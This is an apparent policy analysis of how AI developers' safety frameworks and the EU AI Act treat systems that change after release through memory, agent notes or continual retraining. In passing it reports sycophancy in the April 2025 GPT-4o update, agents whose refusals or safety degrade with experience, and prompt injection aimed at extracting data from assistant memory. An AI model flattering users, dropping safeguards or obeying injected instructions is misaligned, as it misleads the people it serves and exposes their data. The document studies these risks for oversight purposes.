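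The Preparedness Framework sets no schedule for retesting released models, but it provides for more frequent tests. OpenAI expected to release better models more often, so it divided its tests into automated "scalable evaluations", which it can run on every covered model, and slower "deep dives" with human experts. A provider that retrains nightly would need something similar.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

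OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. It sets out how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It also adds a calendar trigger for new assessments, which the company's Preparedness Framework lacks. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

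Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report, its record of a model's risk assessment, for each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The six-month schedule therefore requires only a decision about updating, which may not lead to new tests. If people at OpenAI look only at the model, they could conclude in good faith every six months that a system with a growing memory has not changed.

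Another, broader clause applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will carry out a risk assessment and update the Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. One example is a material change in capabilities "through further post-training", meaning training that comes after the first large stage. Case C fits this closely. Another example is a material increase in risk from the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems. Memory in ChatGPT could reasonably count as such an integration, and an agent's accumulated experience could count as use. This document doesn't mention memory or personalization by name either.

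The framework also provides for "light touch evaluations", smaller tests of whether OpenAI needs more safeguards or a new report. Possible triggers include the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These cover more of the four cases than any other trigger at OpenAI, but the company says only that it "may" run the tests "from time to time".

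OpenAI could also account for learning systems when it justifies a release. Its written justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks might no longer hold. One of these could be a certain number of months of stored experience, or a certain number of updates. The framework does not require such a condition, but OpenAI could add one without amending the framework.

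OpenAI already relies less on release tests for manipulation, because it considers many of these risks, such as influence campaigns, better suited to monitoring after release than to model evaluations beforehand. Memory strengthens the case for monitoring, since an assistant that knows a person well has more information to draw on if someone uses it to manipulate them.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

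Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated April 2026, centres on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could enable severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels so that tests can show when a model is getting close to one.

For a model that changes, the framework includes a check when a post-training run ends and a test of whether the change is a "substantial modification". That phrase has a different meaning in EU product law.

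These triggers suit a developer that finishes training a model, tests it and then releases it. They are harder to apply to the four cases. Saving a note does not complete a training run, so whether Cases A and B require a new assessment would depend on whether Google DeepMind counts a change in the surrounding system as a substantial modification of the model. Case C has training runs, but it isn't obvious when one is complete. The alert thresholds are still useful in every case, because a system can cross one however it gained the skill, but they give no warning until someone runs the test.

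### The four cases compared

The table shows how each framework's triggers apply to the four cases. OpenAI's column combines its two frameworks.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: assistant with memory | Risk Report on the model every 3–6 months; nothing prompted by memory | Possibly one assessment when memory launches; six-monthly decision, which may lead to no update | No training run to complete; depends on the reading of "substantial modification" |
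| B: agent with notes and scripts | Same as Case A, with more attention to risky agents inside the company | Covered if the agent substantially extends what AI can do; optional light-touch tests; EU clause on use and integration | Same as Case A, although an alert threshold would catch the gain if someone ran the test |
| C: nightly retraining | Risk Report every 3–6 months; separate analysis if the total gain is significant | Six-monthly decision; optional light-touch tests; EU clause on further post-training | Every night's run counts as complete, or none does |
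| D: weights for each customer | Can analyse similar models as a group; unclear if a private version is "publicly deployed" | Assessment when OpenAI first allows fine-tuning; later versions ordinarily need no more safeguards | Same as Case C, multiplied by the number of customers |

Cases A and B show the same weakness in all three columns. The frameworks assess models, or deployments when a company changes them, but a memory store grows without the company doing anything. The calendar triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI usually prompt a review of the model rather than the whole system. If the companies test the model without a realistic memory, they may get the same result as last time.

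Anthropic's rule allowing it to analyse similar models together makes sense in Case D, because the company could not write a report on every customer's version. But it has to justify each grouping, and the versions in a group would gradually become less similar as they learned from different customers.

### Why nightly training breaks some triggers

Case C has the most triggers, but several of them stop working when training never pauses. A trigger tied to a new model needs a clear difference between a new model and the old one. If each morning's version counts as a new model, the developer must do about 180 assessments every six months, or nearly 900 at the fastest pace Cursor has described, a new version every five hours. If all the versions count as one continuing model, the developer doesn't have to do any, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that reading.

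The term "completed run" raises the same problem. A training run usually ends when the developer decides the model is ready. In nightly training, each version's users supply the data for the next version, so training stops each night only because of the schedule. The developer can count each night as a run or the whole process as one unfinished run.

OpenAI's six-monthly decision has a related problem because it exempts a developer that will release a more capable model within a month. With nightly retraining, a slightly better model is always due the next day, so on a literal reading the exemption would always apply. But if the next day's version counts as a more capable model, it should also go through the tests that OpenAI runs before deploying a model. The company could not reasonably treat the update as a new model for the exemption but not for the tests.

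A trigger based on measured change can still work for a system that learns after release if the developer compares each version with the last one it fully assessed. Suppose a developer promises to reassess when a score on dangerous tasks rises by T points, and the score rises by d points each night. With that comparison, the trigger fires after T/d nights. If T = 10 and d = 0.2, that is 50 nights, and a developer that started with a safety margin of 20 points would still have half of it left. If the developer instead compares each version with the previous one, the trigger never fires as long as d is less than T.

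Comparing the model with the previous night's version also fails for statistical reasons. Suppose the model succeeds on about 30% of the tasks. To detect a gain of 0.2 points between two independent tests, at two standard errors, the developer would need about 420,000 tasks in each test, compared with fewer than 200 for a gain of 10 points. Tests for dangerous skills are often small and expensive, so developers could not use them to detect such small nightly gains.

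Anthropic's old fourfold rule compared a model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. Its current off-cycle rule compares a model with every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public. Under both rules, small gains add up. OpenAI's exemption for unchanged capabilities applies when they have not changed since the last update to the Model Report. OpenAI's rule on incremental updates is weaker because it gives no baseline and covers only "unexpectedly" large gains. A company that retrains its model every night to improve it would expect gains, so the rule might not cover them.

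A calendar trigger avoids these problems, because the date arrives whatever the developer calls its updates. But if the system changed suddenly soon after one report, the next could be months away. More frequent dates would shorten the wait, but could leave less room for thorough tests. Anthropic found that its three-month interval pushed its teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive testing. One solution would be to run quick automated tests often, always comparing the results with those of the last fully assessed version, and to run thorough tests on fixed dates. OpenAI already has both kinds of test, but has not committed to running them on a schedule for released models.

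### The developers' reply

The developers' best reply is that their tests already allow for models becoming more capable after release. For its capability tests, OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best scaffolding available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. It aims to match what a determined adversary could get out of the model, which months of ordinary use would rarely exceed.

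Anthropic's 2025 policy went further. It required informal forecasts of how much additional training and elicitation would improve results before the next comprehensive assessment. It also left headroom in case someone used Anthropic's own fine-tuning products to make a model more dangerous in the months after testing. That situation comes close to Case D, and the headroom was meant to avoid the need to reassess every customer's version. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

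The reply is strongest on capability. If testers have already removed a model's refusals, the model does not become more capable than the version they tested just by learning to refuse less after release.

It is much weaker on safeguards. A Safeguards Report can rely on the claim that malicious users cannot get the dangerous skill out of the model because it refuses and resists attempts to get around its refusals. If those refusals weaken through use, this claim may no longer be true, even if the capability estimate still is. This is worth checking because the coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after practice on ordinary bugs. Filters separate from the model would make up for some of the loss.

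In both frameworks, OpenAI also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolding and other techniques keep improving. It adds a margin to account for this, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI can act quickly when test results arrive during development, as it did with Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days.

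The same approach could work for learning systems. If a company cannot tell how much a year of stored experience will add to a system's capabilities, it can assume the system will reach the next threshold and put the stronger safeguards in place at release. Learning would then matter less until the system approached the threshold after that. This would be expensive for systems that never come close to the first of these thresholds, and it would not help at the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for that level in its 2025 framework, and would halt further development until it had.

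The strength of the reply depends on the size of the margin, which outsiders mostly cannot check. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. Anthropic's current policy no longer requires the forecasts or the headroom. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says it hopes Risk Reports will stay applicable for several months. That implies some allowance for change, but the policy does not require Anthropic to state how much.

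## What companies published when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gained memory

The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no rules about memory, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind's would apply to it. Each company therefore decided for itself what to check before adding memory to its chat assistant. All three added it between February 2024 and October 2025, and their announcements explained how users could control what the assistant remembered. Only Anthropic reported testing how memory changed its assistant's behaviour, and the published accounts of those tests include no figures.

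### The launches

OpenAI published the first announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), on February 13, 2024, when it began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users. They could ask the chatbot to remember something or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI extended memory to most plans that September. On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT also began to use what it could gather from all of a user's past conversations, not only a list of saved facts. OpenAI announced this in a short update at the top of the 2024 post.

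Google's notice was even shorter. In *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, Citron (2025) told subscribers that Gemini could now use relevant past chats in its answers.

Anthropic's Claude could search past chats on request from August 2025. On September 11, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude would now remember business customers' preferences and projects without prompting, a change Anthropic described in *Bringing memory to teams at work*. Individual subscribers began to get the feature on October 23, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

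OpenAI also launched an agent in July 2025 with memory switched off, and explained why in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

| Date | Feature | What appeared | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 13, 2024 | ChatGPT saves facts about users (trial) | Product notice from OpenAI | User controls, limits on sensitive data, unspecified steps to assess bias |
| September 5, 2024 | The same, for most plans | Update to the notice | Alerts when ChatGPT saves something |
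| February 13, 2025 | Gemini recalls past chats | Product notice from Citron | User controls |
| April 10, 2025 | ChatGPT uses all past chats | Update to the 2024 notice | Separate switches for saved facts and past chats |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent, without memory | System card from OpenAI | Risk that attackers could steal data from memory |
| September 11, 2025 | Claude remembers business customers' work | Product notice from Anthropic | User controls, a promise of more testing before wider release |
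| October 23, 2025 | The same, for individual subscribers | Statement on safety tests, reported by Axios | Harmful patterns, over-accommodation, getting past safeguards |

Anthropic also gave developers a memory tool in September 2025 that lets an agent save files in one session and open them in the next. This is close to Case B.

### Privacy controls

Most of what the companies published is about privacy, meaning what the assistant may save and who can see, change or delete it. In its 2024 post, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. According to Fortune (2024), the company also designed the memory feature to refuse to save passwords and passport numbers.

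Deleting a chat did not delete the memories ChatGPT had formed from it, so users had to delete those separately. Although individual users could opt out and business customers' data was excluded, OpenAI could also use memories to improve its models. Information saved for one person, as in Case A, could therefore help train a model that everyone uses.

ChatGPT can draw on more information than it could then. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal in May 2026, it added a control called "memory sources" that shows users some of the context behind an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

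Anthropic now sets firmer limits on what Claude saves. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026), Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting. Even then, it does not save government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy. The ban on content that violates the policy could help with safety, because it should keep clearly dangerous material out of Claude's memory. It would not exclude a note whose content is harmless but which makes Claude too agreeable.

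These controls are useful because deleting a false memory should stop it from affecting later answers. But a list of saved facts does not show how those facts change the assistant's judgement. Someone who owns a coffee shop can check that ChatGPT has remembered this, but can't tell whether the memory has made it more likely to praise a bad business plan. To find out, a tester has to ask the same questions with and without the memory and compare the answers. That comparison assesses conduct, and repeating it on difficult tasks would assess capability.

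### Anthropic's tests of Claude's memory

When Anthropic gave memory to business customers, it acknowledged "new safety considerations" and said it would keep testing before expanding the feature. Six weeks later it said it had done extensive safety testing. According to Axios's summary of the company's account, the aim was to confirm that memory would not reinforce harmful patterns or lead to over-accommodation or attempts to bypass safeguards. The summary does not make clear whether those attempts would come from users or from Claude.

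In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*, Anthropic said its tests had found "areas where Claude's responses needed refinement" and that it had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". So memory affected Claude's answers enough for the company to change the feature before releasing it more widely.

Neither outlet reports how often the problems occurred, how much history the test accounts held, or how well the adjustments worked. The amount of history matters because Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose as an agent's memory grew. Claude's users could also import memories from ChatGPT or Gemini, so a new subscriber could start with memories that another company's system had created.

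Anthropic has since changed the feature considerably. In October 2025, subscribers had to turn memory on. By August 2026, it was on by default for everyone except business customers, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Claude now updates its memory during a conversation instead of afterwards, and it shares one memory between ordinary chat and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Anthropic reports no new safety tests in its August announcement, though it may have run some. The October tests assessed the feature at one point in time, and both the feature and the memories have changed since.

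### An agent without memory

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and read a user's connected accounts. This exposed it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI worried that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data from ChatGPT's memory, so it launched the agent with memory disabled and said it might revisit the decision.

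Its test results support the caution. The model resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmation steps that OpenAI added. Turning memory off was the strongest precaution in any of these launches, but OpenAI did it to prevent data theft. The system card's section on memory does not discuss what an agent might learn from its own experience.

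Thirteen months later, Anthropic took the opposite course with Cowork, which shares memory with Claude's chat in both directions. If a hidden instruction reached the shared memory during a task, it could influence later conversations. Anthropic does not discuss this risk in its announcement. Models have since become harder to fool, at least with known methods, but attackers also invent new ones. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that OpenAI's main new model resisted every known attack through connected apps in the company's test set.

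### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, two weeks after ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

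OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning that uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. Each signal has a relative weight, so adding one reduces the influence of the others.

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

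OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the launch process. It decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

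The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention memory. One of its remedies was to offer users more personalization. Three days later, in the longer account, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's memory of a user had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. This is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before launch and so probably had little data on memory's effect.

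The episode resembles a slow version of Case C. Users' reactions shaped the weights of a shared model, and the resulting behavior reached everyone who used it. OpenAI could undo the change because it still had the earlier version, but restoring a model does not by itself restore users' saved memories. If ChatGPT had saved a misguided plan it had just praised, the entry could have remained after OpenAI withdrew the flattering model. OpenAI does not say whether it looked for such entries.

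Afterwards, the company promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These commitments all apply to launches, so none covers a memory store that grows between launches.

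### Do system cards in 2026 test models with memory on?

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) on May 5, the same day it announced that ChatGPT would draw more on users' past chats, files and email. The card does not mention memory. OpenAI tested the base model for disallowed content without the product's added safeguards, to make sure the model's own behaviour was acceptable. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but it does not cover the personal information that the product would add to its answers.

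Two of the tests come close to covering memory. In one, simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and adapt to the model's replies. These conversations can reveal problems that a single question would miss, but they do not simulate a relationship built up over months of separate chats. In the other, a user introduces themselves with a name more common among men or among women, and graders look for harmful stereotypes in the model's answers. In effect, this measures how one personal detail changes an answer, while a memory store could supply hundreds of such details.

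OpenAI also reviewed the model's responses during live experiments and found no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Some users in the experiments probably had memory on, so the results offer some evidence about the whole system. But OpenAI does not report separate results for users with and without memory, so readers can't tell whether memory made a difference.

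The August card for GPT-5.6 follows the same approach, and its table of contents lists no section on memory. It does track one model through several updates, comparing the original GPT-5.5 Instant with its May and June versions. Their scores for handling sexual content were 0.836, 0.989 and 0.970 respectively, where 1 is best. OpenAI could measure these changes because each update produced a fixed version to test. Users' memory stores have no version numbers, although testers could build a few typical ones and reuse them with every new model.

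Some cards do report tests in which a model can keep and use its own notes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a long period. This measures skill at a long task, which is relevant to Case B, but not how an assistant treats someone it knows well.

The cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 cover ChatGPT's everyday models and can't show what every company did in 2026. Companies also run tests they don't publish. But good results from testing a model without memory are limited evidence about a system that has it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's alignment tests, cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

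### Was a frontier assessment necessary?

Companies may have published little about memory because it posed no severe risk, so there was little to assess. Their frameworks cover only extreme harm, and an assistant's notes on someone's diet are unlikely to increase the risk of that. OpenAI's capability tests also allow for some improvement in a model after release. For example, it tested GPT-5.5 Instant's hacking skills with much more reasoning than the model uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic also introduced memory gradually, and users could turn it off. This explanation is probably right for dangerous capabilities in Case A.

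The other explanation is that nobody was required to find out. The GPT-4o episode shows how this can happen even at a company that tests a great deal. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time but had not put it on its launch checklist, so good results on the other checks counted in favour of release. Similarly, no rule required a test of memory, and a user who looked only at the privacy settings would not have noticed that the test was missing.

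Cost is part of the reason. Researchers at MIT found in February 2026 that personalization features can make models more agreeable. One of them, Jain, said it is easy to argue in hindsight that companies should run such evaluations, but that they take a lot of time and investment, and that human participants are expensive. Pulipaka and colleagues, who called the safety risks of long-term memory "largely overlooked", ran cheaper tests from outside the companies, and a developer could run the same tests before each launch.

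The companies' own statements suggest there were problems to find in how the models behaved with memory. Anthropic tested Claude's memory and then adjusted it, and OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse for some users. Most of this harm would be far too small for a frontier framework to cover, but it can still be serious for the person affected. Memory has since come up in lawsuits against OpenAI.

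The case for skipping a frontier assessment also weakens as agents start to use chat memory. An assistant that remembers a manager's name and how she likes her updates is still Case A. When an agent that prepares budgets and reports uses the same memory and adds to it, the system is closer to Case B, where experience can improve its capabilities. Anthropic connected chat memory and agents in a product update, without releasing a new model.

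## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The companies could choose their own checks for memory, but the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification" after release. The Act exempts learning that the provider planned and assessed at the start, so its drafters expected some systems to keep changing. The rule covers only high-risk systems, and the requirements behind it do not apply until December 2027.

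An AI system is high-risk if other EU product law requires it to have an independent safety check, or if its provider intends it for a sensitive use on the Act's list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a listed use. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

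### What counts as a substantial modification

A law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the text in force since July. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it has at least one of two effects:

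- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if no new customer receives the system and the current one simply keeps using it.

Learning will rarely change a system's intended purpose, because the Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A recruitment tool could gradually learn to favour applicants who seem unlikely to ask for a raise, and its intended purpose would still be ranking applicants. Whether a learned change counts as a substantial modification therefore depends almost entirely on whether it affects compliance.

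The Act's test for substantial modification is vague. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance. The preamble is broader, and the European Commission's *Recital 128* page shows that it calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but create no duties of their own. Under the broader wording, almost any retraining would count as a substantial modification, because new data can always shift accuracy a little. Without an exemption, continual learning would be impractical for high-risk systems.

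### The exemption for planned learning

Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the changes. The recital describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

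The Act requires a provider using the exemption to describe the planned changes in detail in its documentation and to explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes. The provider's signed and dated test reports must also cover these changes. US medical-device regulators have a similar exemption for planned changes.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), by the information-systems professor Daniel Schnurr, describes the limits set in the original risk assessment as an envelope. Learning within the envelope can continue without a new assessment, but learning beyond it could create new risks. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series it appeared in, but Schnurr takes full responsibility for the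 paper's conclusions.

The Act does not specify what an envelope should contain. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might declare that it will retrain the model every month on applications for the same kinds of jobs. It could promise that accuracy will stay above 85% and that no demographic group's shortlisting rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. It could also commit to testing each version and restoring the previous one if a test fails.

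It is unclear how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. Nobody can list the exact changes that future data will cause, so a very strict reading would exempt almost nothing. A very loose reading would let a provider write "the system will learn from use" and never assess it again. The requirement to explain how the system will stay compliant suggests a middle reading, in which the provider sets the method and limits in advance but not the result.

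Article 3(23) complicates this because its definition of substantial modification already excludes any change the provider foresaw. A provider could foresee that its system will learn but be unable to describe how. A court would probably hold learning systems to the more specific rule in Article 43(4), since otherwise that rule would add little.

Article 15(4) applies to learning systems even when their changes don't count as substantial modifications. Providers must design these systems to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks older applicants slightly too low. Employers then hire fewer of them, so the next round of training data contains fewer successful older employees, and the tool ranks older applicants even lower. The provider must address this feedback loop even if each round of retraining stays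 inside the envelope.

### The idea's origins in product law

The concept comes from EU rules for products such as machines and toys. A manufacturer shows that a product is safe before selling it, so regulators need to know when an altered product is effectively a new one. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 notice on these rules, gives three criteria, which CERRE summarises. An altered product counts as new if:

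- the change affects its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
- someone supplies the altered product or, where relevant, puts it into service.

Under the Blue Guide, a change is a substantial modification only if the hazard changes or the risk grows. The AI Act covers any unforeseen change that affects compliance. If learning makes a system more accurate, the update would probably not be a substantial modification under the Blue Guide, but this is less clear under the AI Act.

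The Blue Guide also requires someone to supply the product or put it into service, whereas Article 43(4) applies even if the current customer just keeps using the system. Article 43(4) suits learning systems better, because they can change while a customer uses them, without anyone supplying anything.

A new conformity assessment may also take less work than the original one, because under the Blue Guide a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected. This would help a provider that adds one tool to a recruitment agent. It would help much less with nightly retraining (Case C), because updating all of a model's weights could affect any of its behaviour.

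The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products and software, has a nearly identical definition. A change after release is substantial if it affects compliance with the law's essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the draft guidance by the law firm Linklaters, the Commission suggested checking whether a software update introduces new threat vectors (ways to attack) or materially alters existing attack scenarios. In the draft, the Commission also considered whether an update changes the likelihood or impact of known risks, according to CERRE.

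The test for substantial modification works well when a company adds a memory feature to a product. Saved memory gives attackers a new place to hide instructions, so adding it could be a substantial modification if the original risk assessment did not anticipate it. The test is harder to apply to what the product saves afterwards, because the guidance concerns updates, and saving a note is not an update in the usual sense.

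The Commission published the final version of its Cyber Resilience Act guidance on July 27, 2026. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples. CERRE thinks the AI Act's guidelines could copy the method but not the thresholds, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with security. For example, a recruitment tool could pass every security check and still be biased.

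### A recruitment system, change by change

CERRE's paper uses the example of an imaginary retailer that buys a system to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed the system only for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. CERRE then considers several changes.

A retailer's HR department might routinely retrain a vendor's hiring model on the last twelve months of applications. The type of data and the purpose stay the same, but the new model's performance may shift slightly for some demographic groups. If the vendor's assessment covered such retraining and the results stay within its limits, the change is not a substantial modification. If the assessment did not cover it, the answer depends on whether the shift is large enough to affect compliance, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for that.

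The HR department might instead change the scoring weights, which set how much each criterion counts towards a candidate's rank and are separate from the weights inside the model, and lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor built the settings screen, so it can hardly argue that it did not foresee customers changing the settings. But it could foresee this without assessing every combination. If it tested only the default settings, a customer could choose a combination that treats some applicants unfairly without changing any code or training data. The vendor could avoid this by limiting the settings to a range it has tested.

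The vendor could also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly affects how accurately the system predicts. The exemption for learning offers little help here, because the change comes from replacing a part rather than from the system learning from experience. The vendor could still have planned for replacements in the original assessment, for example by specifying the tests that any new model must pass. CERRE adds that it is unclear how changes to a general-purpose model, which has its own rules under the Act, interact with the duties on the high-risk systems built from it.

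A new use is the clearest case of substantial modification. For example, an HR department might start using a recruitment system to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It adds a feature that analyses video recordings, along with performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor did not use to train or test the model. The Act lists promotion separately from recruitment as a high-risk use, so the intended purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature may also change the system's performance and risks. CERRE concludes that this is likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. A customer that makes such a change can become the provider.

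CERRE finds the case harder if the retailer leaves the system unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises. Ranking applicants for a finance director's post is still recruitment, but the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop work.

### The four cases in recruitment

None of the four test cases is automatically high-risk. A chat assistant that remembers a food allergy is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and neither is a typical coding agent. To see how the exemption would apply, suppose each case involves a recruitment tool that has passed a conformity assessment.

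| Case | What the provider could declare in advance | What would probably fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| A: assistant that remembers a recruiter's preferences | Which kinds of preference it may save, with tests on typical sets of memories | A saved preference that pushes one group's results past the declared limit |
| B: agent that writes its own screening notes and scripts | Permitted tools and subjects, and human approval of new scripts | A script that adds a function, such as searching applicants' social media |
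| C: ranking model that retrains every night | Type of data, performance limits, and tests before each release | A version that breaches the limits, or one trained on a new kind of data |
| D: separate weights for each employer | The same method and limits for every employer's version | A version that learns from one employer's biased hiring record |

Case C fits the exemption best. The provider controls the training, can test a fixed version each morning and can go back to the previous one. However, nightly training needs new data from real users, as Cursor's does. The Act excludes testing before release from its scope, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that trying an updated version on some users of a live service could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. Nightly retraining seems closer to deployment, since every user gets the new version.

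In Case A, most memories would be easy to plan for. A memory that a recruiter likes short summaries should not change who gets a job, but a memory that the recruiter prefers candidates without career breaks could, because it would disadvantage many parents. The provider can ban some kinds of memory and test others, but a recruiter's preferences could interact in ways the tests didn't cover.

There are good arguments for treating saved memories as a change to the system, although a provider might argue that they are only input data. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and then uses to produce an output, and a retrieved note fits that description. But Recital 128 describes learning as a change in how a system carries out its functions, which saved notes can cause. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risk includes additional data sources and agent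 scaffolding, even when the model stays the same. The rule on feedback loops also fits memory well, because an agent's notes are outputs that later become inputs.

The AI Act assesses systems, whereas the companies' frameworks mostly assess models. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". If a regulator accepts that memory is part of the system, the Act can cover Cases A and B even though the weights never change.

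Case B is the hardest to plan for. A provider can limit an agent's tools, but it cannot easily predict the lessons the agent will record over several months. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, a customer-service agent behaved consistently for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed, so an envelope based on the first 50 rounds would have looked sound. The provider would need limits it can check while the system is in use, as well as a forecast of the system's behavior.

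Case D has the same envelope as Case C, but the provider must check it for each customer. If the provider serves 500 employers, and each version has a 2% chance of going outside the envelope in a year, it should expect about ten breaches a year. Each breach would affect a different employer's applicants, and an average across all 500 versions could hide the breaches.

### Who checks the envelope

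The provider chooses how broad the envelope will be. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it affects who has to reassess the system later. A broad envelope lets the provider update the system for years without a new assessment, and lets customers retrain or adjust it without making a substantial modification.

Two requirements limit how broad an envelope a provider can set. The provider must show that the system will remain compliant throughout the envelope, so a broader envelope should require more evidence. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider that lets accuracy fall a long way would therefore have to tell its customers, who might then choose another product.

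Recruitment tools and most other uses on the Act's list, however, go through a procedure called internal control, in which the provider reviews its own quality management and technical documents. An authority can demand these documents later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the envelope first.

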